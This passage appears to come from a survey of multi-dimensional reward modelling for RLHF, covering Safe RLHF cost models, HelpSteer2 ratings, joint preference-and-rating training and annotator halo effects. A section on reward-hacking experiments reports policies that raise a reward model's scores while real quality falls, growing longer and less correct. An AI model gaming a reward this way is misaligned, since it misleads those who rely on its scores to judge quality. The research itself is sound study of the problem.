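- Chain: whether the reasoning is complete, correct, in order and free of repetition. A program checks this if the task prescribes the steps, and a language model does so otherwise.

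Five models wrote candidate responses, and Cai and colleagues paired responses to the same prompt when their scores on a dimension differed. Some pairs contain two strong responses, while others have a wider gap in quality. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss. Rubric scores often tie, and they hoped the trained models would learn to separate responses with equal scores.

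They then merged the three reward models into one, which is cheaper to run. All three started from the same language model, with parameters θ₀, so the researchers added up the changes that training had made:

θ_merged = θ₀ + (θ_Style − θ₀) + (θ_Element − θ₀) + (θ_Chain − θ₀)

The three sets of changes were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This suggested that adding them might do little damage.

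| Dimension | Random choice | Rubric scores | Separate reward model | Merged reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 79.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 |
| Element | 49.63 | 60.27 | 66.32 | 65.77 |
| Chain | 45.41 | 47.80 | 50.46 | 46.84 |

The Style figures show how often each method ranked a reference text above a model-written one. The other figures measure the quality of the responses that each method picked from five candidates. The separate reward models beat the rubric scores on all three dimensions. Merging them reduced performance only slightly on Element, but on Style and Chain the merged model did worse than the rubric scores that had supplied its training data. The changes interfered with each other despite their low similarity.

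The advantage of specialised labels was also modest. Skywork-Qwen, a general-purpose reward model of the same size trained on far more data, scored 78.50 on Style, 68.04 on Element and 50.19 on Chain. It scored higher than the specialised model on Element and almost as high on Chain.

### Deciding what people should label

Developers can also have people label some pairs and a language model label the rest. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, introduced MultiPref and a method for choosing which pairs people should label.

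1. People and a language model label the same pairs.
2. The researchers create many datasets that mix the two kinds of label in different ways, train a reward model on each, and test it on a benchmark.
3. They use the results to train a second model, which predicts a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled.
4. For a new dataset, they consider many ways of dividing the pairs and pick the one with the highest predicted score.

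The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than either human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The method sends a pair to people only if human labels on similar pairs tend to improve the benchmark score, so its choices depend on the benchmark. A developer could apply it to each dimension separately, for example by sending a pair to people for harmlessness labels and to a model for coherence labels.

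Wang and colleagues also used human labels to test how well reward models judge particular qualities. Their benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 examples and includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed.

People can also check a model's reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques of response pairs with critiques written by people. Even strong models gave a flawed critique for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. This estimate relies on another language model's comparisons of the critiques, which were right on about 90% of 49 hand-labelled examples.

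In one illustration, a model compares two answers about the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure, whereas a person points out that the second contains historical errors. The model's overall preference is right, but a correctness label based on its critique would be wrong. Studies that check only overall preferences can therefore overestimate how well a model labels individual dimensions.

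Wang and colleagues trained judge models to produce critiques closer to human ones, which also improved the judges' choices. Because human critiques are expensive, they used a small set to train another model to assess the remaining critiques. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

### Bias across dimensions

Many researchers worry that a language model's biases will affect every dimension it scores. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that models can favour certain response lengths, styles and positions in the prompt. Suppose a model adds half a point to long answers on all four UltraFeedback dimensions. Averaging the four scores reduces random errors, but the extra half point remains. Human annotators have biases too, but these vary from person to person, so some cancel out across a large group.

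One reply is that people are hardly more consistent. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority choice 68.6% of the time. But these were overall comparisons, so they don't show whether GPT-4's honesty or truthfulness scores match people's.

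Similar averages can also hide large differences. Cui and colleagues trained a policy on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and people compare its responses with those of other models.

| Test set | Wins according to GPT-4 | According to Claude 3 Sonnet | According to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
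| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is close to the human average because it was too generous on two test sets and too harsh on the third. Claude, which comes from a different company, was further from the human figure on AlpacaEval and UltraChat. The samples total only 266 pairs, but they suggest that a second model is not a reliable check on the first. Zhang and colleagues found that their improvements held up when two other models did the scoring, but all the judges may share a bias.

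Narrower questions seem to help more. Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models of various sizes on pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version. With a rubric, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often, and the smallest judges improved most. However, a rubric may work better for catching planted faults than for catching a general preference for long or confident answers, and a model-written rubric can have biases of its own.

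Some developers avoid using a model's own evaluations as labels. In RLBFF, the model only reports what people wrote, and anyone can check its quotations against the comments. A program computes LexReward's Style scores without evaluating the content, but these scores are easier to exploit. A policy could match the sentence lengths and vocabulary of real court judgments without writing good legal prose.

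## Turning the labels into reward models

To train a reward model, a developer needs a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Comparisons, safety labels and ratings each need a different loss. The developer must also decide whether to train a separate network for each dimension or one network that scores every dimension.

### One Bradley-Terry model for each dataset

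The simplest method is to train a Bradley-Terry model on each dataset of comparisons, as Dai and colleagues did with the helpfulness data in Safe RLHF. The loss is the same as for overall preferences, with the more helpful response as the chosen one. In the running example, response A explains how to read the partner's messages and response B declines, so training on the helpfulness comparison raises A's score relative to B's. Training on the harmlessness comparison with the same loss would raise B's score instead.

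Dai and colleagues trained their helpfulness and harmlessness models separately. Both began as copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round of training onwards, the researchers added a small penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large:

penalty = 0.01 × (average squared score)

The Bradley-Terry model comes from settings such as games, where each player can meet many opponents. Annotators usually compare a response with only a few others, and never with a response to a different prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked why the model works with such sparse comparisons, and proved a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry reward models built from deep networks. Using the text as input helps because what the network learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs.

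### The cost model in Safe RLHF

The harmlessness data in Safe RLHF includes a safety label for every response, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would ignore. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a cost model, C, with a longer loss. The safety label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. If annotators judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

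The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry ranking loss. The other two use the labels to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it.

The label terms also follow from the Bradley-Terry model. Imagine that every prompt has a response y₀ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An unsafe response y is more harmful than y₀, and the probability of that judgement is

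P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

If y is safe, y₀ is the more harmful of the two:

P(y₀ more harmful than y) = σ(0 − C(y)) = σ(−C(y))

Since s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, both probabilities equal σ(s · C(y)). The label term is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a safety label counts as a comparison with y₀. Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula.

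Suppose that partway through training, A has a cost of 0.8 and B has a cost of −0.4.

| Term | Judgement | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A is more harmful than B | σ(1.2) = 0.769 | 0.263 |
| Label for A | A is more harmful than y₀ | σ(0.8) = 0.690 | 0.371 |
| Label for B | y₀ is more harmful than B | σ(0.4) = 0.599 | 0.513 |
| Total | | | 1.147 |

The cost model already gives both responses costs on the correct side of zero. B contributes the larger label term because its cost is closer to zero, and further training would lower it.

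The ranking term matters most when both responses have the same label. Response D, which vaguely suggests looking at the partner's phone, is labeled unsafe, as A is. The label terms push both costs above zero, but only the ranking term trains the model to give A a higher cost.

The two kinds of term can also conflict. Suppose 90% of annotators would label A unsafe, and the same share would label D unsafe. The label terms alone would give both responses a cost of 2.2, the logarithm of 9 to 1 odds. If 95% of annotators also rank A as more harmful than D, the ranking term alone would make A's cost 2.9 higher than D's. No pair of costs can satisfy both, so training produces a compromise. A cost therefore isn't exactly the log-odds of an unsafe label, although its sign still predicts the label.

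The PKU-SafeRLHF paper by Ji and colleagues gives the cost-model loss without the ranking term. This is probably a mistake, because the paper describes the loss as a ranking loss with added classification terms and later states that the model was trained with a ranking loss. A developer who copied the formula would get a loss of 0.884 for A and B instead of 1.147, and would train an ordinary safety classifier, which would not learn from the judgement that A is worse than D.

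Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a policy with a safety classifier's output as the cost. According to GPT-4's comparisons, this improved harmlessness much less than using the full cost model did. One likely reason is that training a classifier does little to make it distinguish very harmful responses from slightly harmful ones, so the policy gets a weaker signal about which changes would help.

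### Why a safety threshold needs safety labels

Without the label terms, a cost of zero would have no particular meaning, because Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt.

Suppose a cost model trained only on rankings gives A and B costs of 0.8 and −0.4, and gives two soup recipes costs of −3.0 and −3.1. Another model might give A and B the same costs but the recipes 1.0 and 0.9. Both models have the same ranking loss, because the difference between the recipes is still 0.1. But with a threshold at zero, the second model would classify both recipes as unsafe and rate them as more harmful than instructions for spying.

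Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting 1.1 from every cost in the second model would move both recipes below zero, but it would also lower A to −0.3, so A would count as safe too. Ouyang and colleagues made this kind of shift when they set the average score of human-written answers to zero, which applies the same constant to every prompt.

The penalty on squared scores doesn't help either. For a given difference between two scores, the penalty is smallest when one is as far above zero as the other is below it. It therefore favours putting zero between the scores of two responses even when both are unsafe.

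Safety labels do fix the constant, because they apply to each response by itself. If annotators label both recipes safe, the label term for a recipe is 1.31 at a cost of 1.0 but only 0.05 at a cost of −3.0, so training favours the lower cost. The imagined response y₀ has a cost of zero for every prompt, which gives all prompts a common reference point.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest, so an ordinary reward model can still guide a policy. Wang and colleagues argue that the constants still make training harder, because the training method doesn't account for how they differ between prompts. Safe RLHF needs more than a ranking because its policy training uses the Lagrangian method to keep the average cost below a limit.

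Ji and colleagues checked whether a cost of zero matches people's boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Annotators graded the safety of responses, with grades of 3 or lower meaning unsafe. The cost model's average score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, as it should. However, scores varied among responses with the same grade, so the threshold is less reliable for a single response than this average suggests.

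### How accurate the Safe RLHF models were

Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model and cost model in each of their three rounds, and tested them on comparisons and labels held back from training. They also trained a pair of models on an equal mixture of data from all three rounds, and used that pair to evaluate the finished policies.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds pooled |
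|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which response is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: which response is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: whether a response is safe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The first-round models' ranking accuracies were below 80%, but not far from the best possible result, assuming that each test label came from one annotator. Annotators agreed with each other on only 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of harmlessness comparisons. If every annotator picks the majority's choice with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 69% agreement implies that p is about 0.81. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match a single annotator's label about 81% of the time for helpfulness, and about 79% for harmlessness. These limits are lower if some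 pairs are harder than others.

Safety classification was much more accurate in the first round than in later rounds. From the second round, the researchers added prompts from successful attacks on the model, and the model had become safer. Both changes probably left fewer responses that were obviously harmful or harmless.

When the researchers pooled the data, both ranking accuracies were lower than in any single round, while safety classification stayed near its level in the later rounds. Pooling may not have made the models worse, because the pooled models were also tested on different data, drawn equally from all three rounds. A model trained and tested on one round may benefit from patterns specific to that round's responses. Still, a developer can't assume that 78% accuracy on one round's data will hold for responses from several versions of a policy.

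### One network with an output for each dimension

Ratings already have an absolute level, so a reward model can learn to predict them directly. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a single network to predict all five ratings. A linear layer takes the network's internal representation at the end of the response and converts it into five numbers. The training loss is the squared error, which for one response is

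loss = Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − lₖ)²

where rₖ is the predicted score on dimension k and lₖ is the human rating. In the earlier example of a yes-or-no question about a pop song, the response "No" had these ratings:

| Dimension | Human rating | Predicted score (invented) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
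| Verbosity | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 0.82 |

The loss depends on the level of the scores as well as their order, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt would change the errors. It also doesn't require a winner and a loser, so the model can learn from two responses with the same rating.

Wang and colleagues give another reason for predicting several ratings. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained on simple preferences may learn to reward length. A model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish length from quality.

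They tested their reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct on a prompt when it scores the better response higher. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset | 79.1% |
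| HH-RLHF | 73.9% |
| The first HelpSteer | 66.1% |

The first HelpSteer has ratings on the same five dimensions as HelpSteer2 but produced the weakest model, so collecting ratings isn't enough to train a strong model. HelpSteer2 had better responses and several annotators for each one. The table can't show whether squared error works better than the Bradley-Terry loss, which Nvidia researchers later tested on the same responses.

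The HelpSteer2 model also scored 92.8% on RewardBench's safety questions, although none of its five dimensions concerns harm. Wang and colleagues did not expect this and suggested that helpful responses may tend to be safe. Such an overlap would be useful on ordinary prompts, but it could also mean that the helpfulness output partly measures harmlessness.

#### Predicting a range of ratings

A drawback of squared error is that it trains the model to predict the average rating when people disagree, so ratings of 4, 4 and 1 lead to a prediction of 3, a score that nobody gave. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, instead trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each dimension.

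The method predicts 19 points in the distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For the 10th percentile, for example, the loss penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that a tenth of scores fall below.

Dorka combined the dimensions into one score and got 91.2% on RewardBench, slightly more than the 90.8% for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts only averages. A developer can also train a cautious policy by giving extra weight to the lowest scores in the predicted range. In an experiment on HH-RLHF prompts, this raised the low end of the range without reducing the average. But the same reward model was used to train the policy and to score the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find fewer bad responses.

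The ranges may not reflect disagreement between people very well either. Much of the training data has only one final score per dimension for each response, so the model has to learn the range from how scores vary among similar responses. Dorka suggests training on annotators' conflicting labels in future.

### Separate networks, shared networks and missing labels

Safe RLHF and Fine-Grained RLHF both use a separate network for each dimension. Fine-Grained RLHF has two error classifiers and one Bradley-Terry model. Separate networks let a developer replace or retrain one model without changing the others. Mistakes in the harmlessness labels can't affect the helpfulness model through training, although annotators may have let one dimension influence their labels for another. However, separate networks take more computation, because every response has to pass through all of them.

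A shared network needs to process each response only once. If two dimensions depend on similar skills, such as recognising a false statement, it can also learn those skills from both sets of labels. But the dimensions may interfere with one another, and a pattern the network learns for one dimension is also available when it scores the others.

Sharing also raises the problem of missing labels. Every response in HelpSteer2 has all five ratings, but a developer who combines datasets will have many gaps. A HelpSteer2 response has no harmlessness ranking, for instance, and a BeaverTails response has no coherence rating. Putting zero in the gaps would teach the model that every BeaverTails response is incoherent. A better method is to leave missing labels out of the loss:

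loss = Σₖ mₖ · (rₖ(x, y) − lₖ)²

where mₖ is 1 if the response has a label for dimension k and 0 if it doesn't.

Dorka's reward model, which follows the design of ArmoRM, is an extreme case, with 19 dimensions from eight datasets. The dimensions include five HelpSteer ratings, five UltraFeedback scores, five scores for computer code and the BeaverTails safety label. The training has four steps.

1. Take an 8-billion-parameter network that someone has already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and freeze it so that its parameters no longer change.
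2. Run every response through the network once and save its internal representation.
3. Rescale the labels for each dimension to run from 0 to 1, because the datasets use different scales.
4. For each dimension, train linear layers on the saved representations, using only responses that have a label for that dimension and no more than 60,000 of them.

Because the shared network is frozen, training on one dimension can't affect the others, even if it has far more labels. But the new layers can use only information that the network already represents in a suitable form. If the network hasn't learned to detect a certain kind of harm, a linear layer can't add that ability.

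Even after rescaling, the same score can mean different things on different dimensions. A score of 0.5 for coherence is the middle of a five-point scale, while for safety it falls halfway between two labels.

### Training on preferences and ratings together

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a shared network on overall preferences and separate ratings at the same time. They reasoned that overall preferences are plentiful while good ratings on several dimensions are expensive, so each kind of label might make up for the other's weakness.

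The network converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, f(x, y), known as features. One linear layer uses the features to predict an overall score, and another uses them to predict a rating on each dimension. The training loss adds the two familiar losses together:

loss = −log σ(w_S · f(x, chosen) − w_S · f(x, rejected)) + Σₖ (wₖ · f(x′, y′) − lₖ)²

Here w_S contains the weights for the overall score and wₖ the weights for dimension k. The preference data and the rated responses (x′, y′) can come from different datasets with different prompts. Each part of the loss uses only data with the right kind of label, so missing labels are not a problem. Both parts change the shared network, which is the main difference from Dorka's method.

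After training, a developer can use the overall score, the average of the predicted ratings, or a mixture of both.

#### What the theorems show

The paper's main theorem concerns the relationship between the overall score and the average predicted rating. After joint training, every response satisfies

average predicted rating ≥ c × (overall score) − ε

where c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that the features have a limited size and vary in every direction, and that the ratings, added together, tend to rise with the overall score.

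The proof assumes that both predictions are weighted sums of the same features. Zhang and colleagues split the weights for the ratings into a part that points in the same direction as the weights for the overall score and a part that doesn't. The first part makes the average rating rise with the overall score at the rate c. The second part can lower the average rating by at most ε, because the features have a limited size.

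Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. A response with an overall score of 2 must then have an average predicted rating of at least 0.8, and a response with an overall score of 3 must have at least 1.3. A policy that raises the overall score therefore also raises the lowest average rating its responses can have. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why the overall score worked about as well in their tests as a mixture of both scores.

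The guarantee is limited. A higher overall score raises the minimum possible average rating, but the response with the higher score could still have the lower average, for example 1.4 against 2.0. If ε is large, the minimum may be too low to be useful. The theorem also covers only the average, so one dimension can get much worse while the others improve. With HelpSteer2, the average includes complexity and verbosity, which aren't always better when higher. Both sides of the inequality are predictions from the same network, so text that exploits the network's errors can raise both.

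Another theorem states that joint training makes both kinds of prediction more accurate than training on either kind of label alone. This is because each label provides information about the shared network's parameters, which reduces the random error in estimating them. A related result connects the two losses through the slope of the logistic function, which is never greater than one quarter. An error of 0.4 in a score difference therefore changes the predicted preference by at most 10 percentage points.

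This argument assumes a very large amount of data and a network that can represent both kinds of judgement correctly. It therefore doesn't account for interference, which arises when a limited network can't model every dimension well. Experiments are needed to determine whether joint training helps in practice.

#### Results on reward hacking

The experiments focus on reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher scores from a reward model without writing better responses. Zhang and colleagues measured real quality with a "gold model", a larger reward model trained on far more preferences. If a policy gets rising scores from the reward model it was trained against but falling scores from the gold model, it is probably exploiting errors in the first model.

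They optimized increasingly hard against the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They raised n from 1 to 405. As n grows, the reward model is more likely to give at least one response a high score by mistake.

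The hardest test used versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model, as reward models, with prompts from a different source than their training data. The overall preferences came from Skywork80K, a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, and the ratings came from HelpSteer2. The researchers compared joint training with several alternatives, including ODIN, which has separate outputs for quality and length, and GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text.

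| Reward model | Gold score during PPO | Gold score as n increased |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separate preference and rating models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but did worse than the preference model alone |
| Joint training | Rose the most | Rose the most |

The separate models are the most useful comparison because they used the same two kinds of label as the jointly trained model. Adding the ratings model helped during PPO, but in best-of-n sampling its errors made the combined score worse. Joint training avoided this problem and needed only one network.

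When the prompts resembled the training data, the gold score under a reward model trained only on preferences rose slowly during PPO and then fell, even as the reward model's own scores kept rising. With joint training, the gold score rose throughout. When the reward model was the larger Mistral 7B and the prompts were unfamiliar, the preference-only model showed no clear reward hacking, although joint training still gave better results. Reward hacking may therefore be less severe with stronger reward models.

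The gold model is a reward model trained on the same collection of preferences that supplied the test prompts, so it can make some of the same mistakes as the other models. As another check, GPT-4o compared the policies' responses to 500 prompts. The policy from joint training won 71% to 76% of comparisons with the policy from preference-only training, depending on the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the responses changed during training. Under the preference-only model, they became longer and more complex but less helpful, correct and coherent. With joint training, all five ratings rose. The ratings came from the jointly trained model, so it isn't surprising that a policy trained against it scored well. The decline under the preference-only model is better evidence, and it fits the worry that overall preferences can teach a model to reward length.

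#### Results on accuracy

Joint training also improved accuracy on RewardBench. Within each row below, the language model and data are the same. The data are either 40,000 overall preferences plus HelpSteer2 or 400,000 overall preferences plus UltraFeedback.

| Model and number of preferences | Overall score, trained alone | Overall score, joint | Average rating, trained alone | Average rating, joint |
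|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The ratings' accuracy improved most, and for some it had been close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the improvement must come from having more data, since the joint model was trained on both datasets. To separate out this effect, Zhang and colleagues converted the HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences and trained on both versions of the same labels. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8%, so joint training can help even without new labels, although the model was still weak.

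A 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.0%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model's 88.8%. But the smaller model also used 40,000 overall preferences and a learned system for weighting the dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

Results on another benchmark, RM-Bench, suggest why the ratings improved. It includes pairs of responses in the same style, one right and one wrong. The two responses should get similar scores for complexity and verbosity, but a model trained only on ratings often gave them quite different complexity scores, and these errors could outweigh a real difference in correctness. After joint training, the variance of the difference between their complexity scores fell from 1.29 to 0.11.

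The balance between the two losses mattered only at the extremes. When the ratings counted for a hundredth as much as the preferences, the predicted ratings were slightly worse than those of a model trained on ratings alone. When they counted for ten times as much, the overall score was slightly worse than that of a preference-only model. Weights in between improved both the predicted ratings and the overall score.

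The experiments support sharing a network between overall preferences and ratings, but they don't compare a shared network with one network for each dimension. Even the "separate" ratings model predicted all its dimensions with a single network. Neither HelpSteer2 nor UltraFeedback has a harmlessness dimension, and most of their dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on dangerous requests, where sharing a network would be most likely to cause interference.

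## Whether annotators and reward models keep the dimensions apart

A separate label is useful only if it records something that the other labels don't. Annotators may give a response similar ratings on every dimension because the qualities really are correlated, or because their overall impression of the response affects every rating. A reward model can also fail to separate dimensions that the annotators distinguished.

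### How closely other HelpSteer2 ratings follow helpfulness

Wang and colleagues published the correlation between helpfulness and each of the other four dimensions for both HelpSteer datasets. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | In HelpSteer2 |
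|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the changes to the stronger models that wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. Almost all the responses were coherent, so differences in helpfulness depended less on coherence and more on factual accuracy. They welcomed the lower figures for complexity and verbosity, because a reward model trained on these ratings is less likely to score answers as helpful because they are long or complicated. Other differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

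Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variance in correctness (0.943² = 0.889). Predicting a response's correctness score from its helpfulness score alone would give a typical error of about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. A separate correctness label therefore adds little on this dataset. It matters most for unusual responses, such as accurate but useless ones, and HelpSteer2 contains few of them. A developer who wanted a reward model to recognise such responses would have to collect them deliberately.

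The definitions explain part of the overlap, since a response that leaves out something necessary loses marks for correctness as well as helpfulness.

### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a general impression of something influences the rating of each of its qualities. An annotator who likes the clear style of a history answer might give it a 4 for correctness without checking the dates. This would produce a high correlation between the dimensions, but so would careful checking, because correct answers are more helpful.

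The HelpSteer2 figures hint that annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness are correlated. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was about 0.79 on each dimension after filtering. If each published score averages three annotators' ratings, and each annotator's errors on the two dimensions are unrelated, the correlation between the scores should be no higher than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is slightly higher.

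This still doesn't prove there was a halo effect. Some annotators may be more generous than others on every dimension. An annotator who misses a factual mistake may also reasonably think the response is more helpful than it is. A better test changes one quality, keeps another fixed, and checks whether the ratings of the fixed quality change.

### Testing annotators with mismatched responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Four language models responded to prompts asking for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Together with the reference text that came with each prompt, this made 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, including factual errors, irrelevant material, repetition and harm. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using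 whatever criteria they thought important.

For some prompts, the researchers replaced the response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response should score badly on relevance but about the same as usual on factual accuracy, because workers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

| Error type | Should the swap matter? | Did workers report more errors? |
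|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistency with the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | No | No |
| Refusal | No | No |
| Factual errors | No | Yes |
| Self-contradiction | No | Yes |

Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided that the response was bad and then expected it to contain other errors. The pattern fits this explanation. Repetition and refusals are easy to see, so a worker's impression of the response should have little effect on those labels. Checking facts takes effort, so workers may rely on their impression instead.

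Some workers may have misunderstood the question instead. If a prompt asks for a description of a kettle and the response describes a lamp, a worker might mark the stated wattage as false because it is wrong for the kettle. In either case, some of the factual-error labels in a dataset would really be about relevance.

The researchers also measured how much each kind of error lowered the overall scores given by the other group. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller effects. Harm had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

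This differs from HelpSteer2, where correctness was almost the same as helpfulness, but the way the ratings were collected may explain the difference. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated both dimensions, and their correctness scale covered missing information as well as false statements. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the people who gave the overall scores had not been asked to look for factual errors and may not have noticed them.

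### How checking for errors changes the overall score

The workers who checked each response for errors then gave it an overall score. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those from workers who had never seen the list of errors. Almost every kind of error was more strongly linked to the overall score among workers who had checked for errors. The researchers call this priming, because the list drew attention to certain faults before the workers formed an overall view.

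Part of the difference would probably appear even without priming. A worker who believes a response contains a false statement will tend to score it lower, and another worker may not share that belief. Comparing one worker's error marks with another worker's overall score would separate the two effects.

The average scores suggest that the list did have some influence. Among workers who had not seen it, the model Falcon 40B came first with 3.79, just ahead of MPT 30B with 3.76. Workers who had checked for errors put MPT first with 3.77, and Falcon dropped to 3.66. Falcon's responses had more than twice as many inconsistencies with the prompt and three times as many relevance errors. The reference texts, which had the most factual errors, fell from third place to last. The differences are small and involve only a handful of systems, so some may be due to chance.

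The order of the questions can therefore affect the labels, just as the safety labels in BeaverTails may affect the helpfulness rankings. MultiPref annotators gave their overall preferences last, so they may have given helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness more weight than annotators who had not just judged those dimensions.

### Confident wording and factual errors

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary how confident the responses sounded. The model was told to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples to estimate the true error rates.

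| Wording | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many factual errors in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the authoritative responses. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to give authoritative responses higher factuality scores, although they were less accurate in this experiment.

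The researchers' figures come from only about 60 responses for each kind of wording, so the apparent rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' failure to notice most of the errors in authoritative responses is much harder to explain by chance.

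The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Better-paid or better-trained annotators might do better. Complex language did not have the same effect, as crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error for simple and complex responses.

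Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Again, the direction of causation is unclear, because a good response may seem more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but only preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in many other ways.

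### Comparing human ratings with a language model's

If a halo effect comes from human impressions, a language model might label the dimensions more independently. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeanLLM*, using feedback that language models wrote about computer science assignments. They defined 16 dimensions, including specificity, motivational tone, advice about next steps, and three kinds of false or contradictory statement. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 100 human-labelled examples then labelled 2,000 pieces.

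Several dimensions were positively correlated in the human labels, but most pairs had a correlation close to zero in GPT-4.1's labels. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to the halo effect. They see GPT-4.1's separation of the dimensions as an advantage, because a friendly tone should not hide a factual error.

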